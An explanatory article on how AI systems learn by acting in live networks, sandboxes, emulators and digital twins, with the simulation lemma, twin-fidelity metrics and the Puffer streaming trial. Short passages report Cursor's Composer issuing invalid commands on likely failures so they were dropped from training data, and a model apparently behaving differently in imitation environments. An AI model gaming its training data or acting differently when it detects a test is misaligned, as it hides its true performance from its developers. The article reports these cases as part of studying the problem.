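# Learning by Acting in Live Systems, Sandboxes and Digital Twins: Safety and Validity

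## Places where an AI system can learn by acting

An AI system can improve by trying actions, observing the results, and becoming more likely to repeat what worked. It can do this in the real system, where a bad trial does some harm, or in a substitute, where a bad trial does almost no harm but what the AI learns may be wrong for the real system. Engineers face this choice in fields as different as cooling plants and web-browsing assistants.

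A controller that sets the tilt of a mobile-phone mast's antennas can learn by tilting the real antennas and recording the resulting data rates, or by doing the same in a computer model of the network. The tilt helps decide which phones get a strong signal, and the best tilt changes as people move about. Yu, Farooq and colleagues (2026) studied such a controller in *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks*. Data from the real network is accurate, but the phones take time to transmit it. Data from the model is quicker to collect but contains errors, because the model places each user somewhat off their true position. Yu and colleagues used a second learner to choose the mix of real and model data, under a cap on the time spent collecting real data. This cut the collection delay by up to 28% compared with a version that used a more ordinary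 learning algorithm. The "physical" network in the experiment was itself a simulation, so the 28% figure was not measured on a working mast.

Learning on a live system can cause harm as well as delay. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* that a half-trained controller in a production network could slow traffic, break service guarantees or disrupt the handover of phones from one cell to the next. Researchers therefore usually let such controllers experiment in simulators, emulators and test networks.

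### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning is the standard mathematical account of learning by acting. At each step the learner receives an observation (such as signal strengths), chooses an action (such as tilting one antenna down a degree) and gets a reward, a number that scores the result (such as the users' total data rate). The action also changes the situation, so the next observation depends partly on that action. The policy is the rule the learner uses to choose an action from an observation. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

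The adding up usually involves discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. In the notation that Lu and colleagues use, slightly unpacked, the learner looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything that chance decides, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. A learner with this goal can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. It also has to be right about consequences many steps ahead, which is why small errors in a model of the world can grow into large errors in the policy.

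A real controller rarely observes the full state of the system, although the textbook version of learning by acting assumes that it does. Network measurements arrive late and in aggregated form, so two quite different situations can produce the same measurements.

Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. A controller that always picks the tilt that looks best so far will never find out that some other tilt is better, so it sometimes has to try one that may well be worse. Trying a worse tilt in a model only uses computing time, but trying it on the mast can freeze somebody's video call.

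### Five environments

The *live environment* is the real system in use, where the learner's actions affect real people, machines or data. Every other environment is a substitute for it.

A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment that runs real software and is meant to contain the software's effects. NIST, the US standards agency, has a glossary entry, *Sandbox*, that collects several official definitions, all based on restricted permissions. A program in a sandbox usually can't reach the file system or the network outside. A coding agent that deletes files in a sandbox really does delete them, but they are files nobody needs.

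A *simulator* is a program that computes how a system would respond, without running the system's own software or hardware. An *emulator* runs real software under imitated conditions, such as an artificial network link with a chosen delay and packet loss rate. People often confuse the two terms. *Quantum Network Simulation and Emulation* (2026) distinguishes them by timing. An emulator has to reproduce a system's interface in real time so that actual devices can connect to it, while a simulator doesn't have to run in real time. In a comparison of ways to check computer networks, *Aether* (2026) rates emulation high on fidelity (how closely a substitute matches the real system in the respects that matter for the task) but low on scale, and simulation medium on both.

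A *digital twin* is a model of one particular real system, kept up to date with data from that system. The twin often helps to control the system as well. It may be a simulator, an emulator or a model learned from data, as long as it is tied to that one system.

In practice the labels overlap. *CSLE* (2026) describes a platform for training automated network defenders. It uses "digital twin" to mean a set of emulated machines and links, and the standard settings for those links come from published measurements of enterprise and wide-area networks in general. *AutoLab* (2026) notes that Colosseum, a large radio-channel emulator, is also called a digital twin. A reader who sees the term in a paper will learn more by asking three questions about the set-up than by relying on the label.

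| Environment | Does real software run? | Does data flow in from the real system? | Can actions reach the real system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live environment | Yes | Yes, it is the real system | Yes |
| Sandbox | Yes | Only what its operators copy in | No, if the isolation holds |
| Emulator | Yes, over imitated conditions | Sometimes, as recorded conditions | Not normally |
| Simulator | No | Only when someone calibrates it | No |
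| Digital twin | Sometimes | Yes, repeatedly or continuously | Often, directly or through a person |

Running the real software in a substitute removes one large source of mismatch with the real system, but the traffic, weather or human behaviour around the software can still differ. With a flow of data from the real system, the substitute can change as that system does. The last column is mostly about safety.

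### Model, shadow and twin

The term "digital twin" came out of planning work at NASA around 2010, and its meaning loosened as it spread from aircraft to factories, cities and patients. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (National Academies, 2024) reports several experts' view that the term has "no common agreed definition". The report's own definition requires a virtual representation that is updated with data from its physical counterpart, can predict, and informs decisions, with information flowing both ways between the two.

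A stricter and widely used scheme from *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) sorts systems by which data flows are automatic. In a *digital model*, people transfer data by hand in both directions. In a *digital shadow*, data flow automatically from the real system to the digital one but not back. In a *digital twin*, data flow automatically both ways, so a change on the digital side changes the real system. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses a car as an example. A design drawing of the car on a computer is a model, and the dashboard that shows its speed and mileage is a shadow.

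The two definitions classify some real cases differently. Suppose doctors update a model of a tumour after each scan and consult it before planning treatment. The model can be a twin under the Academies' definition, which allows for people in the loop, but it is at most a shadow under the automatic-flow test.

*AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) surveyed 22 studies in which AI systems train in "twins" and found that 19 used genuine twins by the strict test, two used shadows and one used a model. Of the 19 twins, 16 ran autonomously, two ran under human supervision and one relied on a person to carry out the actions. These counts are weak evidence that true twins have become more common since 2018, when Kritzinger and Karner found them scarce in the manufacturing literature. Half of the 22 studies concern communication networks and only two concern manufacturing. Liu and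 David also excluded papers in which the twin was absent or unclear before they counted, so their 86% does not estimate how often the label is deserved in general.

The strict test also doesn't measure accuracy. A digital copy can exchange data perfectly in both directions and still be a poor likeness of its counterpart. The surveyed papers were weak here, averaging 45.5% on whether they described their simulation method clearly. Once the return flow is automatic, a mistake in the digital copy becomes an action in the real system with nobody in between.

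### Learning while in use

The settings described so far are used to train a system before deployment. A system can also keep learning from its own interactions while people use it, which is called runtime learning. It takes three forms, which differ in what changes and how fast.

The most direct form of learning from live use updates the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a language-model assistant learns from what follows each of its actions. If the user asks the same thing again, a separate judging model scores the action as a failure. If a test passes, it scores the action as a success, and if the user spells out a correction, it turns the correction into a hint for training. The weights change while the assistant keeps serving requests. The experiments with personal assistants used simulated users, so they show that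 the system works but not how well it would work with real people.

Periodic retraining is slower than continuous updating. The operator collects data from deployment, trains a new version and swaps it in. Fugu, a video-streaming algorithm that *Learning in situ* (2019) introduced, relied on a predictor of transmission times that its developers retrained every day on a million samples from the previous two weeks. Retraining Fugu on fresh data helped little. According to *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024), over almost three years the retrained version beat a copy frozen in February 2019 by 0.17% in picture quality and spent about 4% less time stalled. Periodic and continuous updating differ in degree. Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, can release a version of its coding model Composer retrained on users' reactions about every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani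 and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Even on that schedule, the company has time to run each new version through a set of tests before releasing it to users.

The remaining form leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores experience outside the model, as notes or records of past attempts that the model reads before it acts. *Learning on the Job* (2026) pairs a fixed model with such a memory. After a failed case, for example, the verified solution is added to it. A memory built by one model also improved the results of another. Operators can read and delete these records, which is much harder with a lesson spread over billions of weights. But records can become outdated or mislead the model, and *Live-Evo* (2026) describes a system that gradually stops retrieving those that have made results worse.

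The evidence conflicts on whether stored experience or weight updates work better. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, ran one small language model through 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time with no adaptation, 49.4% with stored experience, and 51.6% with both stored experience and weight updates. Stored experience gave the largest gain of any single method, but it also led the model to skip checks that the task required. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found the reverse on a task where an attacking model kept changing its tricks to make an assistant break its rules. Stored examples left the success rate slightly below its starting point of 27.2%, while the best method of updating weights raised it to 75.2%. A likely reason is that notes on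 old attacks help little against new ones, though the two studies also used different models and methods.

Mirtaheri and colleagues obtained the first of these results by giving the model 16 parallel attempts at each task, each in a fresh copy of the environment, and learning from the comparison. A benchmark allows this, but a live environment doesn't. Fallah and colleagues stress that one cannot simply reset the real world and try again, so their system had to learn from a single attempt at each situation. Learning that depends on many retries is therefore sandbox learning, even when it happens at runtime.

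### Safety and validity

Safety here means avoiding three kinds of harm. First, a trial action can directly harm a real machine or customer during exploration. Second, the system can learn the wrong lesson, so that a policy that scored well in training fails and causes harm after deployment. Third, an action can go outside the limits its designers set, as when a command meant for a test machine reaches someone else's server.

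Both live environments and sandboxes can be dangerous places for an AI system to learn. A sandbox confines the system's actions only as well as someone has configured it, and one excess network permission is enough to let those actions reach outside systems. Even perfect isolation would not keep a wrong lesson inside the sandbox, because operators deploy the trained policy outside it.

Validity is whether a lesson or measurement from one setting holds in the setting where people will use it. The sim-to-real gap is how much worse a policy performs in the real system than in the substitute. The National Academies define the validation of a model as a judgement of its accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". The intended use matters because a digital twin that is accurate enough for choosing antenna tilts may be useless for predicting when a part will break.

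Even in an accurate environment, the reward has to reflect what the designers want. Otherwise, the learner may find ways to earn it that accomplish nothing, which researchers call reward hacking. The measured results also have to carry over to real environments. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Cursor's Composer 2, said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell an imitation environment from a real one, and behaves differently in it. He gave no figures, but if he is right, a test score from an imitation environment partly measures how the model behaves in imitations.

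Jackson and colleagues write that the hardest part of a programming environment to simulate is the person giving the instructions, and live use removes the need to simulate that person. They also argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users notice when the work isn't done, whereas in a simulation a cheating model gets a higher score. As they acknowledge, this holds to the extent that the reward captures what users want, and their own experience at Cursor shows how it can fail. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which its model, Composer, had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those failures were then left out of the data. The data therefore gave a false picture of Composer's performance, even though every record came from a real user with a real task.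 Cursor fixed the fault by counting invalid commands as failures.

Live records have another limitation that cleaning can't remove, which is that they show only what followed the actions somebody took. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate from these records how a different policy would have performed, but it has little evidence where the new policy would do something the old one never tried. Passive shadow deployment doesn't solve this. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the new controller receives the same live observations as the old one and proposes actions, but only the old controller's actions take effect. Engineers can check that the proposals arrive on time and break no rules, but they can't see how the network would have responded.

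## How errors in a digital twin limit what transfers

Unlike records from the live system, a digital twin can predict how the system would respond to actions nobody has tried on it. These predictions come from a model that is always somewhat wrong. How much the errors limit what transfers to the live system depends on their size, how far ahead the learner has to plan, and whether the trained policy often operates in situations where the errors occur.

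The basic result is the *simulation lemma*, which bounds how far a policy's total reward in a model can differ from its total reward in reality. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their learner explored an unknown environment, built a model of the states it had visited often, and planned inside that model, so they needed to know how accurate the model must be for the plans to be good. Their version assumes a bound on the error in each transition probability and looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Later versions bound the total error in each set of next-state probabilities instead, and Lobel and Parr (2024) give a short proof of that form in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

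### The simulation lemma, step by step

A *Markov decision process* can describe both the real system and its twin. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The twin has the same states and actions as the real system, but its rewards and probabilities differ slightly from the real ones.

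Rewards lie between 0 and R. The twin's reward is wrong by at most eᵣ in any state. Its transition probabilities are wrong by at most eₚ in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute errors over all possible next states. For example, if the true probability that a network queue overflows at the next step is 20% and the twin's is 19.5%, the error is 0.005 for "overflow" and 0.005 for "no overflow", so the L1 distance is 0.01.

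Now run one fixed policy in both. Let V(s) be the discounted total reward it can expect in reality from state s onwards, and let a hat mark the twin's version of anything. Each value is an immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r̂(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtract the twin's line from the real one. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′) on the right splits the difference into three parts:

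V(s) − V̂(s) = [r(s) − r̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The reward part is at most eᵣ. The last part is an average of the gaps at the next states, so if D is the largest gap at any state, that part is at most γD.

The middle part, which comes from the wrong probabilities, takes a small trick. V always lies between 0 and R/(1−γ), the total from collecting the maximum reward for ever. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so their differences add up to 0, and taking the same constant away from every V(s′) leaves the sum unchanged. Take away the midpoint, R/(2(1−γ)). What remains of V is never further from zero than R/(2(1−γ)), so the middle part is at most γeₚR/(2(1−γ)). Putting the pieces together gives

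D ≤ eᵣ + γeₚR/(2(1−γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ eᵣ/(1−γ) + γeₚR/(2(1−γ)²)

This compares one policy in two places. An operator has a different worry, because they will deploy π̂, the policy that did best in the twin, when some other policy π* may be the best in reality. The loss from that choice splits up too:

loss = [real value of π* − twin value of π*] + [twin value of π* − twin value of π̂] + [twin value of π̂ − real value of π̂]

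The middle bracket can't be positive, since no policy performs better than π̂ in the twin. Each outer bracket is the difference between one policy's performance in the twin and in the live system, so each is at most D, and the loss is at most 2D.

If R is 1, eᵣ is 0 and eₚ is 0.01, as in the queue example, then with γ at 0.9 a policy can collect at most 10, and the gap between twin and reality is at most 0.9 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.45. With γ at 0.99, a policy can collect at most 100, and the gap is at most 49.5. The same error in the twin could therefore account for up to 4.5% of the maximum return at 0.9 and about half of it at 0.99.

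### Long horizons and the worst case

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps that count, which is ten when γ is 0.9 and a hundred when γ is 0.99. The transition term contains the square of this quantity because a longer run gives the twin more chances to get the next state wrong, and each wrong state affects more later steps. Ten times the horizon therefore means about a hundred times the gap. A wrong reward does less damage because it doesn't affect later steps, so the reward term contains 1/(1−γ) without the square.

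Doubled, the limit at γ = 0.99 is a loss of 99 out of 100, which is no guarantee at all. It doesn't follow that a policy from such a twin will fail. Some of the excess comes from the proof, which adds a fresh eₚ of misplaced probability at every step, until the total misplaced is more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions of states, which shrinks by a factor of at worst 1 − eₚ/2 per step and never drops below zero. For R = 1 they get

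D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−eᵣ)/(1−γ(1−eₚ/2))

In the running example that is 0.43 instead of 0.45 at γ = 0.9, and 33.1 instead of 49.5 at γ = 0.99.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this limit, so nobody can improve on it without further assumptions. In their case, the real system stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the twin, the same state has a 0.5% chance per step of moving to another state that gives no reward and has no exit. The worst case therefore requires an error that always goes in the same direction and a mistake from which the system never recovers. Some systems have traps like that, such as a robot that can fall down the stairs, but a congested phone network usually clears.

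An exact version of the lemma shows what matters when there is no trap. Zhang (2025), in *Generative Models*, proves it for runs of fixed length, and Jamieson, in *Statistical RL*, gives the discounted form. For a twin with correct rewards, the gap in value equals the sum, over the states and actions the policy passes through, of

γ Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)] V(s′)

with later steps discounted as usual. Errors in states the policy never reaches contribute nothing. Neither do errors that shift probability between equally good states, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose that at γ = 0.99 the twin misplaces half a per cent of the probability at every step, but that the system recovers quickly, so that the best and worst states differ in value by only 1. The gap is then at most 0.99 × 0.005 × 1 / 0.01, or about 0.5 out of 100. The twin is exactly as inaccurate as before, and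 the limit on the damage is a hundred times smaller.

### Why training finds a twin's errors

An error matters if the policy goes where the error is, and training decides where the policy goes. Unfortunately it tends to go there.

Suppose that ten actions are equally good, and that the twin's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but training picks the action with the highest estimate. The highest of ten such errors averages about 1.54, so the chosen action looks, on average, about 1.54 better than it is. With a hundred actions, the average overestimate is about 2.5.

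So far the only harm is a disappointing result, because all ten actions were equally good. But if there is an eleventh action that the twin models perfectly and that is better than the others by 1, training will choose a worse action whenever at least one of the ten random errors exceeds 1, which happens 82% of the time. This bias appears in the last bracket of the loss breakdown above, which is the amount by which the twin overrates the policy it led the operator to choose.

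Reinforcement learning repeatedly makes this kind of selection over whole policies. For example, a twin of a phone network might leave out the interference between two neighbouring masts at full power. If the old controller never ran both at full power, nobody would have noticed the omission. Full power on both masts would look excellent in the twin, and a learner that explores would find that setting and keep using it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) calls this *simulator exploitation*. It resembles reward hacking, except that the fault is in the modelled physics and the reward may be sensible.

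### Why average accuracy misleads

Developers usually build a model from data by making its one-step predictions as accurate as possible on average over the records. But that average weights each situation by how often it occurred under the old policy, and the new policy will lead to different situations.

Dann and colleagues measure the mismatch with a *coverage constant*, κ. They compare how often a policy takes an action in a given state with how often that state and action appear together in the records, and κ is the largest such ratio for any policy of interest. Their limit on the error in a policy's value is the average error on the records, multiplied by κ and by a factor for the horizon. If a twin is right in 99% of the recorded steps and badly wrong in the other 1%, a policy that spends all its time in that 1% has a κ of 100, and the twin is badly wrong at every step. If a policy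 of interest uses an action that never appears in the records, κ is infinite and the limit guarantees nothing.

A good twin can also have low average accuracy. Dann and colleagues imagine a room with a television showing static. A model that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly, yet it predicts every policy's reward perfectly, because the reward doesn't depend on the television. Training a model of limited size to predict the static may cause errors in its predictions of the parts of the room that do affect reward.

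A digital twin must get more right than the best achievable total. A twin of several slot machines, for example, could have the correct payout for the best machine and nonsense for the rest. If conditions then shifted a little and another machine became the best, the twin wouldn't help find it.

Dann and colleagues propose to build the simulator as one side of a game. An opponent looks for the policy whose value the simulator estimates least accurately, and the builder changes the simulator to reduce that error. They prove that this search amounts to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the simulator's one-step error. On continuous control tasks, the method cut prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best achievable performance in the true environment. But the search needs real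 transitions from the places where the model is worst, so outside the laboratory somebody has to use the live system to try the actions whose results the twin predicts least accurately.

### The digital-twin bisimulation metric

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks*, looked for a single number that would tell an operator, before deployment, whether a twin is good enough to train in. They adapted the bisimulation metric, an older measure of how differently two states of the same process behave, so that it compares a state of the real system with a state of the twin. The distance between real state s and twin state t is

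d(s,t) = max over actions a of { |r(s,a) − r̂(t,a)| + γ W(P(·|s,a), P̂(·|t,a); d) }

W is the Wasserstein distance. If each set of probabilities is a heap of sand spread over the states, W is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where moving a unit of sand from s to t takes d(s,t) units of work. Two states are therefore close if every action earns about the same reward in both and leads to next states that are themselves close. Because the formula defines d in terms of itself, it is solved by setting d to zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. The first round compares immediate rewards, the next adds the rewards one step later, and after n rounds the remaining error is at most γⁿRₘ/(1−γ), where Rₘ is the largest difference between a real reward and a twin reward for the same action in any two states.

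The twin's score is the largest distance between any state and its own copy. Misplaced probability raises this score very little if it lands on states that behave alike, and in this respect the metric is a better measure than the L1 distance. The guarantee is

loss in reality ≤ [2/(1−γ)] × score + [(1+γ)/(1−γ)] × loss in the twin

where "loss in the twin" is how far the policy falls short of the best policy there, usually because training stopped early.

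As a worst-case limit, this is weaker than the simulation lemma. If an operator knows only that eₚ is 0.01, the guarantee at γ = 0.9 is 9.0 out of 10, against 0.9 from doubling the simulation lemma, because the new limit contains an extra factor of 1/(1−γ). A training shortfall of 0.1 in the twin adds 1.9 to the new limit, but would add only 0.1 under the three-bracket argument. The new part is the score, which can be far below its worst case when the twin's mistakes are harmless.

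Each round of computing the score takes a number of operations that grows with the fourth power of the number of states, which Tao and colleagues regard as infeasible for realistic networks. They offer a faster version that replaces the Wasserstein distance with half the L1 distance. The number of operations then grows only with the square of the number of states, but the score no longer distinguishes harmless mistakes from serious ones.

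Data is the harder problem because the real probabilities are unknown and have to be estimated from samples. Tao and colleagues give a formula for how many samples are enough. For a toy system with 100 states, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ at 0.9, estimating the easier-to-compute score to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 150 million samples of every action in every state, from the real system as well as from the twin. Even then, an error of 0.1 in the score changes the guarantee by 20, when the largest possible total reward is 10. A tighter analysis would surely reduce the number of samples, but it would still require trying every action in every state of the live network, including the bad ones that the twin was built to avoid.

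The experiments concern admission control, where a controller decides which service requests a 5G network should accept for three classes of traffic. Tao and colleagues trained controllers in twins with wrong arrival rates, service times or profits, then ran them in a simulation with the correct settings, which stood in for the real network. Over hundreds of tests, the worst loss rose roughly linearly with the size of the twin's error, which matches the form of the guarantee. The tests give little evidence about whether the guarantee is tight. For errors in the probabilities, they measured the discrepancy at only a few representative states because the full set was too large.

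### Fidelity for a task

*Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) turns the metric into a more general proposal, *task-centric fidelity*. Engineers normally check a network twin part by part, asking, for example, whether the radio model is accurate and whether the simulated users move like real ones. Tao and colleagues would compare only the states the controller receives, the actions it takes and the rewards that follow. If a radio map with a resolution of one metre scores as well as one with a resolution of ten centimetres, the operator can use the coarser map.

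They tested this on a single real base station serving a surveillance camera, a gaming laptop and a phone streaming live video. From 36 hours of recordings they built 100 candidate twins, all neural networks, with different sizes and amounts of training. They trained a controller in each twin and deployed all 100 controllers. The twins with the lowest mismatch scores reliably produced good controllers. Twins with poor scores produced controllers of varying quality, since a bad twin can still yield a good controller by luck. Ordinary prediction error was a weaker guide, and several twins that predicted traffic well produced controllers that worked badly. Training only in the five best-scoring twins gave a controller about as good as the best of the 100, and it reduced the performance lost to testing inferior controllers on the live network by over 97%.

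This is better evidence than the simulations, and it bears directly on the weakness of average accuracy. But it covers only one task on one small network, and the researchers tuned the reward weights to make the effect of fidelity easy to see. The way they collected data raises another doubt. Tao and colleagues correctly write that the network's response to an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it, and they conclude that samples taken under the existing policy are enough. But the guarantee covers every action, and those samples lack the actions that the existing policy never takes.

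A digital twin can be useful for some purposes even if its success rates are inaccurate. *TwinRL* (2026) describes a twin of a robot that inserts a hexagonal block. Success rates in the twin could differ from the real ones, but the twin largely preserved the ranking of starting positions by difficulty. That ranking is enough to decide where the real robot should practise, but not to reliably predict its success rate.

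### What the remedies assume

The most direct remedy is calibration, which means adjusting the twin until its output matches measurements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends comparing whole distributions of quantities such as traffic load, delay and bursts of lost packets, and testing the twin on real recordings not used in the fitting. It also recommends checking extremes separately, such as the delay that only one packet in twenty exceeds, because a twin may match average traffic but fail on rare bursts. Calibration assumes that some setting of the twin's parameters would reproduce the real system, and that the measurements include the conditions the new policy will create. The second assumption is doubtful whenever the measurements were taken under the old policy.

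Engineers who can't determine a digital twin's parameters precisely can train a policy across a range of values instead. *TwinBridge* (2026) lists randomising appearance and dynamics among the established methods in robotics. Each training run uses new values for properties such as friction, weight and lighting, so a policy that exploits one wrong value does badly in the next run. This works if the real values lie inside or near the range and one policy can cope with the whole range. If the range is too wide, the policy compromises to handle conditions it will never meet.

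Randomisation is usually meant to produce a policy that does well on average over the range. Robust training is meant for the worst case, and selects the policy whose lowest value over a set of models is as high as possible. If the real system is in the set, the policy will do at least that well in reality. Somebody has to specify the set, though, and Dann and colleagues point out that no such set is available when the model is learned from data. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, several models trained on the same data, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. This assumes that the models disagree where they are wrong, but models trained on the same data can easily share a mistake.

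A penalty for uncertainty lowers the twin's reward for actions on which there is little data. If the penalty is always at least as large as the twin's error, the twin never overestimates a policy's reward, so training has no overestimates to exploit. In the example with eleven actions, subtracting 2 from the estimate of each of the ten uncertain ones reduces how often training misses the best action from 82% of cases to about 1%. But if one of the ten were actually better than the safe action by 1, training with the penalty would miss it about five times out of six. The method therefore assumes that the uncertainty estimate is high wherever the error is high, and that the operator can accept missing some improvements.

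Mixing real data with data from the twin, as Yu and colleagues did for antenna tilt, reduces the effect of the twin's errors but brings back some of the drawbacks of live trials. In network defence, researchers run sensitivity tests, varying a twin's settings to see when a policy fails, but these tests cover only the settings the researchers thought to vary.

None of these remedies covers a mechanism that is missing from every model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions drone simulators that model movement correctly but ignore battery ageing. Even if an engineer randomises the wind, load and motor strength, every simulated drone will still have a new battery. An ensemble of such models will give similar estimates of how far the drone can fly, so the penalty for uncertainty will be small where it should be large. The simulation lemma doesn't help either, because it assumes that the twin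 and reality share the same states, and the twin's states don't include battery age. Comparing the twin with recorded flights would reveal the problem, provided that some of the recorded drones had old batteries.

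## Video streaming: training in simulation against learning on the live Internet

Video streaming is a good test of how much a simulator's omissions matter, because researchers have run the same algorithms in simulators, in emulators and with tens of thousands of real viewers. A bad decision only blurs or freezes the picture for a few seconds, so a university group can try an unproven algorithm on the public.

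### How a wrong choice freezes the picture

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and compresses each chunk into several versions of different sizes. Larger versions look better but take longer to arrive. The viewer's device keeps a buffer of downloaded video that has not yet played, and before each new chunk an algorithm decides which version to send. Engineers call this *adaptive bitrate selection*, where bitrate is the amount of data per second of video.

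Let b be the seconds of video in the buffer, s the size of the next chunk, c the speed at which it arrives and T its playing time. Once the chunk has arrived, the buffer holds

b′ = max(0, b − s/c) + T

The picture freezes, or stalls, whenever the download time s/c is longer than b. Suppose that the best version of a two-second chunk is 11 megabits, the worst is 0.4, and the buffer holds four seconds of video. At 2 megabits per second, the best version takes 5.5 seconds to arrive, so the picture stalls for 1.5 seconds. The worst version arrives in 0.2 seconds but looks bad. The algorithm must choose a version without knowing c, and a large chunk now leaves less video in the buffer if the connection slows later. Reinforcement learning is designed for decisions with delayed consequences, and several groups have applied it to this problem.

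### The Puffer trial

Researchers at Stanford University built Puffer, a free website that streams live American television, to compare such algorithms on real connections. Puffer randomly assigned each visit to one algorithm, and viewers didn't know which one they had. The main comparison in *Learning in situ* covers 637,189 streams, totaling 13.1 years of video, from eight months of 2019.

The experiment compared five algorithms. BBA allows larger chunks when the buffer is fuller. MPC-HM plans several chunks ahead, assuming the connection will run at an average of its last five measured speeds, and RobustMPC-HM is a more pessimistic version of it. Pensieve is a neural network that picks each chunk directly, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replayed recorded connection speeds. Fugu plans ahead like MPC-HM, but uses a neural network trained on Puffer's own records to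 predict how long each chunk will take.

| Algorithm | What it learned from | Time stalled | Picture quality | Average time on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Live records | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 33.6 min |
| MPC-HM | Nothing | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 30.8 min |
| BBA | Nothing | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 32.1 min |
| Pensieve | Simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 31.6 min |
| RobustMPC-HM | Nothing | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 31.0 min |

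SSIM measures picture quality by how closely the compressed picture resembles the original, and higher is better. Stalls were rare. Even BBA's 0.19% is about seven seconds per hour, and 96% of streams never stalled. Slow connections accounted for 14% of the viewing time but 83% of the stalls.

Pensieve had beaten BBA and both planners in its developers' own tests, which were mostly in emulation. On Puffer, its picture quality was lower than BBA's, and it stalled only slightly less, a difference that could easily be chance. To give it a fair test, the Stanford group had asked its developers for advice, trained six versions and deployed the best. But Pensieve aims for a high bitrate, while the other four algorithms received the picture quality of every version of the coming chunks and aimed for high quality. Part of Pensieve's deficit in picture quality may therefore come from its goal rather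 than from where it trained.

Fugu had the best picture and stalled less than everything except RobustMPC-HM, which kept stalls low by sending a poorer picture. Viewers with Fugu also stayed 5 to 9% longer. The whole difference came from visits of more than three hours, and the researchers could not explain it, so it doesn't prove that people noticed the improvement.

### Fugu's predictor and planner

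Fugu uses its neural network only to predict download times. The network receives the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, the server's internal statistics about the connection, and the size of the proposed chunk. It returns a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time, from under a quarter of a second to over 9.75 seconds.

An ordinary planning program does the rest. It considers the next five chunks, about ten seconds of video, and looks for the sequence with the highest expected total of

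quality − λ × (change in quality since the last chunk) − μ × (seconds stalled)

With λ at 1 and μ at 100, one second of stalling lowers a plan's score as much as losing 100 decibels of picture quality, so the planner strongly favors plans with little risk of stalling. It sends the first chunk of the best plan, measures how long the chunk took and plans again.

This design avoids most of the difficulty of learning on a live system. Each chunk that any algorithm sends gives the predictor a correct answer within seconds, so training is ordinary supervised learning from records. Fugu doesn't have to try bad actions to learn their effects, because the site's other algorithms already send chunks of many sizes. Pensieve's network, by contrast, learns which decisions work best over a whole stream, so it needs an environment that responds to its decisions.

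Most of the safety comes from the planner. Whatever the network predicts, the planner can only pick one of ten versions of the next chunk, and it picks again two seconds later using a new measurement. The worst possible result is a blurred or frozen picture, but how often the picture freezes still depends on the predictor. Fugu stalled five times as much when the Stanford group replaced the probabilities with a single best guess, although this test covered only 39 days of viewing. It stalled 2.5 times as much when they replaced the neural network with a simple linear model, in a test covering 448 days of viewing.

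### Training on an imitation of the Internet

The Stanford group also trained a version of Fugu in an emulator. Real browsers played a ten-minute clip over an artificial link with a fixed delay of 40 milliseconds and a capacity that followed recordings of American home broadband. This version then served real viewers for about two months in early 2019. It performed far worse than every other algorithm on the site, including those that involved no training. Only the training data had changed, so this is the trial's cleanest evidence that the training environment mattered. The emulator also predicted the other algorithms' live performance poorly. In the emulator, Pensieve stalled least and MPC-HM had the best picture, but neither was true on the live site.

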